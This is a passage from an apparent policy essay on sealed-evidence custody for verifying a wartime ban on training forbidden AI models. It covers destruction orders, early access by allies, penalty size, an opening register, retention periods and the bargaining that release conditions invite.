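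A government facing defeat may want to destroy evidence. In August 1945, Japanese officials burned large quantities of documents before the occupation forces arrived. Such a government could destroy any share of the key it held and ask friendly custodians to destroy theirs. Custodians should ignore a destruction order from a single state, and any custodian that destroys its share in an emergency should have to account for it afterwards.

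An ally of the inspecting state may want to see the records early, perhaps to decide whether to keep fighting or because its own AI companies would profit from a checkpoint. If the ally also hosts a custodian, it can pressure that custodian directly. The agreement should list the states that may request access, and the facility should send only its findings to both parties, at the same time. The inspecting state could then share the findings with its ally but would have no records to pass on.

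Because the winner may also have cheated, the custodians in a mutual agreement should draw samples from both archives on the same day, without needing either government's consent.

### Penalties, registers and destruction

Cankaya uses a standard rule that a penalty deters cheating if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden run is worth $100 billion to a government and the chance of detection is 80 per cent, the penalty must be more than $125 billion. Lehmann observes that an automatic penalty can take only money the parties have already deposited, and Libya's entire deposit was worth $4.6 billion. Fines could discourage late deposits or careless custodians, but they could hardly deter a run that a government expected to win it the war.

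A register of openings would be easy to keep. Each entry would list the date, the state that asked, the records opened, the custodians who took part, the finding and a hash of the previous entry. A custodian accused of leaking could then at least show every official opening, which the International Atomic Energy Agency could not do after Iran's accusation. But four custodians who secretly pooled their shares would not record the opening. The public should see the register only after the war, because the requests might reveal what the inspecting state suspects.

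The two governments could also agree to destroy the records after a set term. This would limit the time in which a stolen share or a broken cipher could expose them, and might make both governments more willing to deposit records. The custodians could do this without collecting the disks, because once four of the seven had erased their shares and every backup, the remaining three could not recover the key.

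A party that cheated could stall until the retention period ran out. The period should therefore start when the facility delivers its first verdict and pause while any request is unresolved. It might last ten years for checkpoints and longer for logs. The custodians should keep the hashes permanently so that historians or a later government could authenticate a copy that survived elsewhere.

### Bargaining over the evidence

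A government that can influence a release condition can demand something in return for meeting it. Iran offered to release its recordings if sanctions ended and threatened to erase them otherwise. After a war, a defeated state could offer to open its records early in return for milder terms, or the inspecting state could promise not to look if its rival gave up territory. If both had cheated, they might agree that neither would ask to see the other's records. Other countries would then learn nothing, even though a forbidden model could endanger them too.

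The objection to the view that custodians should open the records as soon as anyone with a right to them asks is that no state would then deposit any, because its enemy would get them during the war. Even Iran's 2021 bargain produced more evidence than having no cameras would have.

The reply justifies waiting until the fighting has stopped or a checkpoint is old, because that protects the secrets in the records. It does not justify waiting for sanctions relief or a border settlement, which only gives a government something to trade. The agreement should allow only conditions that protect secrets. It should also let other member states request an opening if the two rivals have not done so within, say, two years of the end of the fighting. The rivals would still bargain over the consequences of a violation, but they could no longer agree between themselves to hide it.
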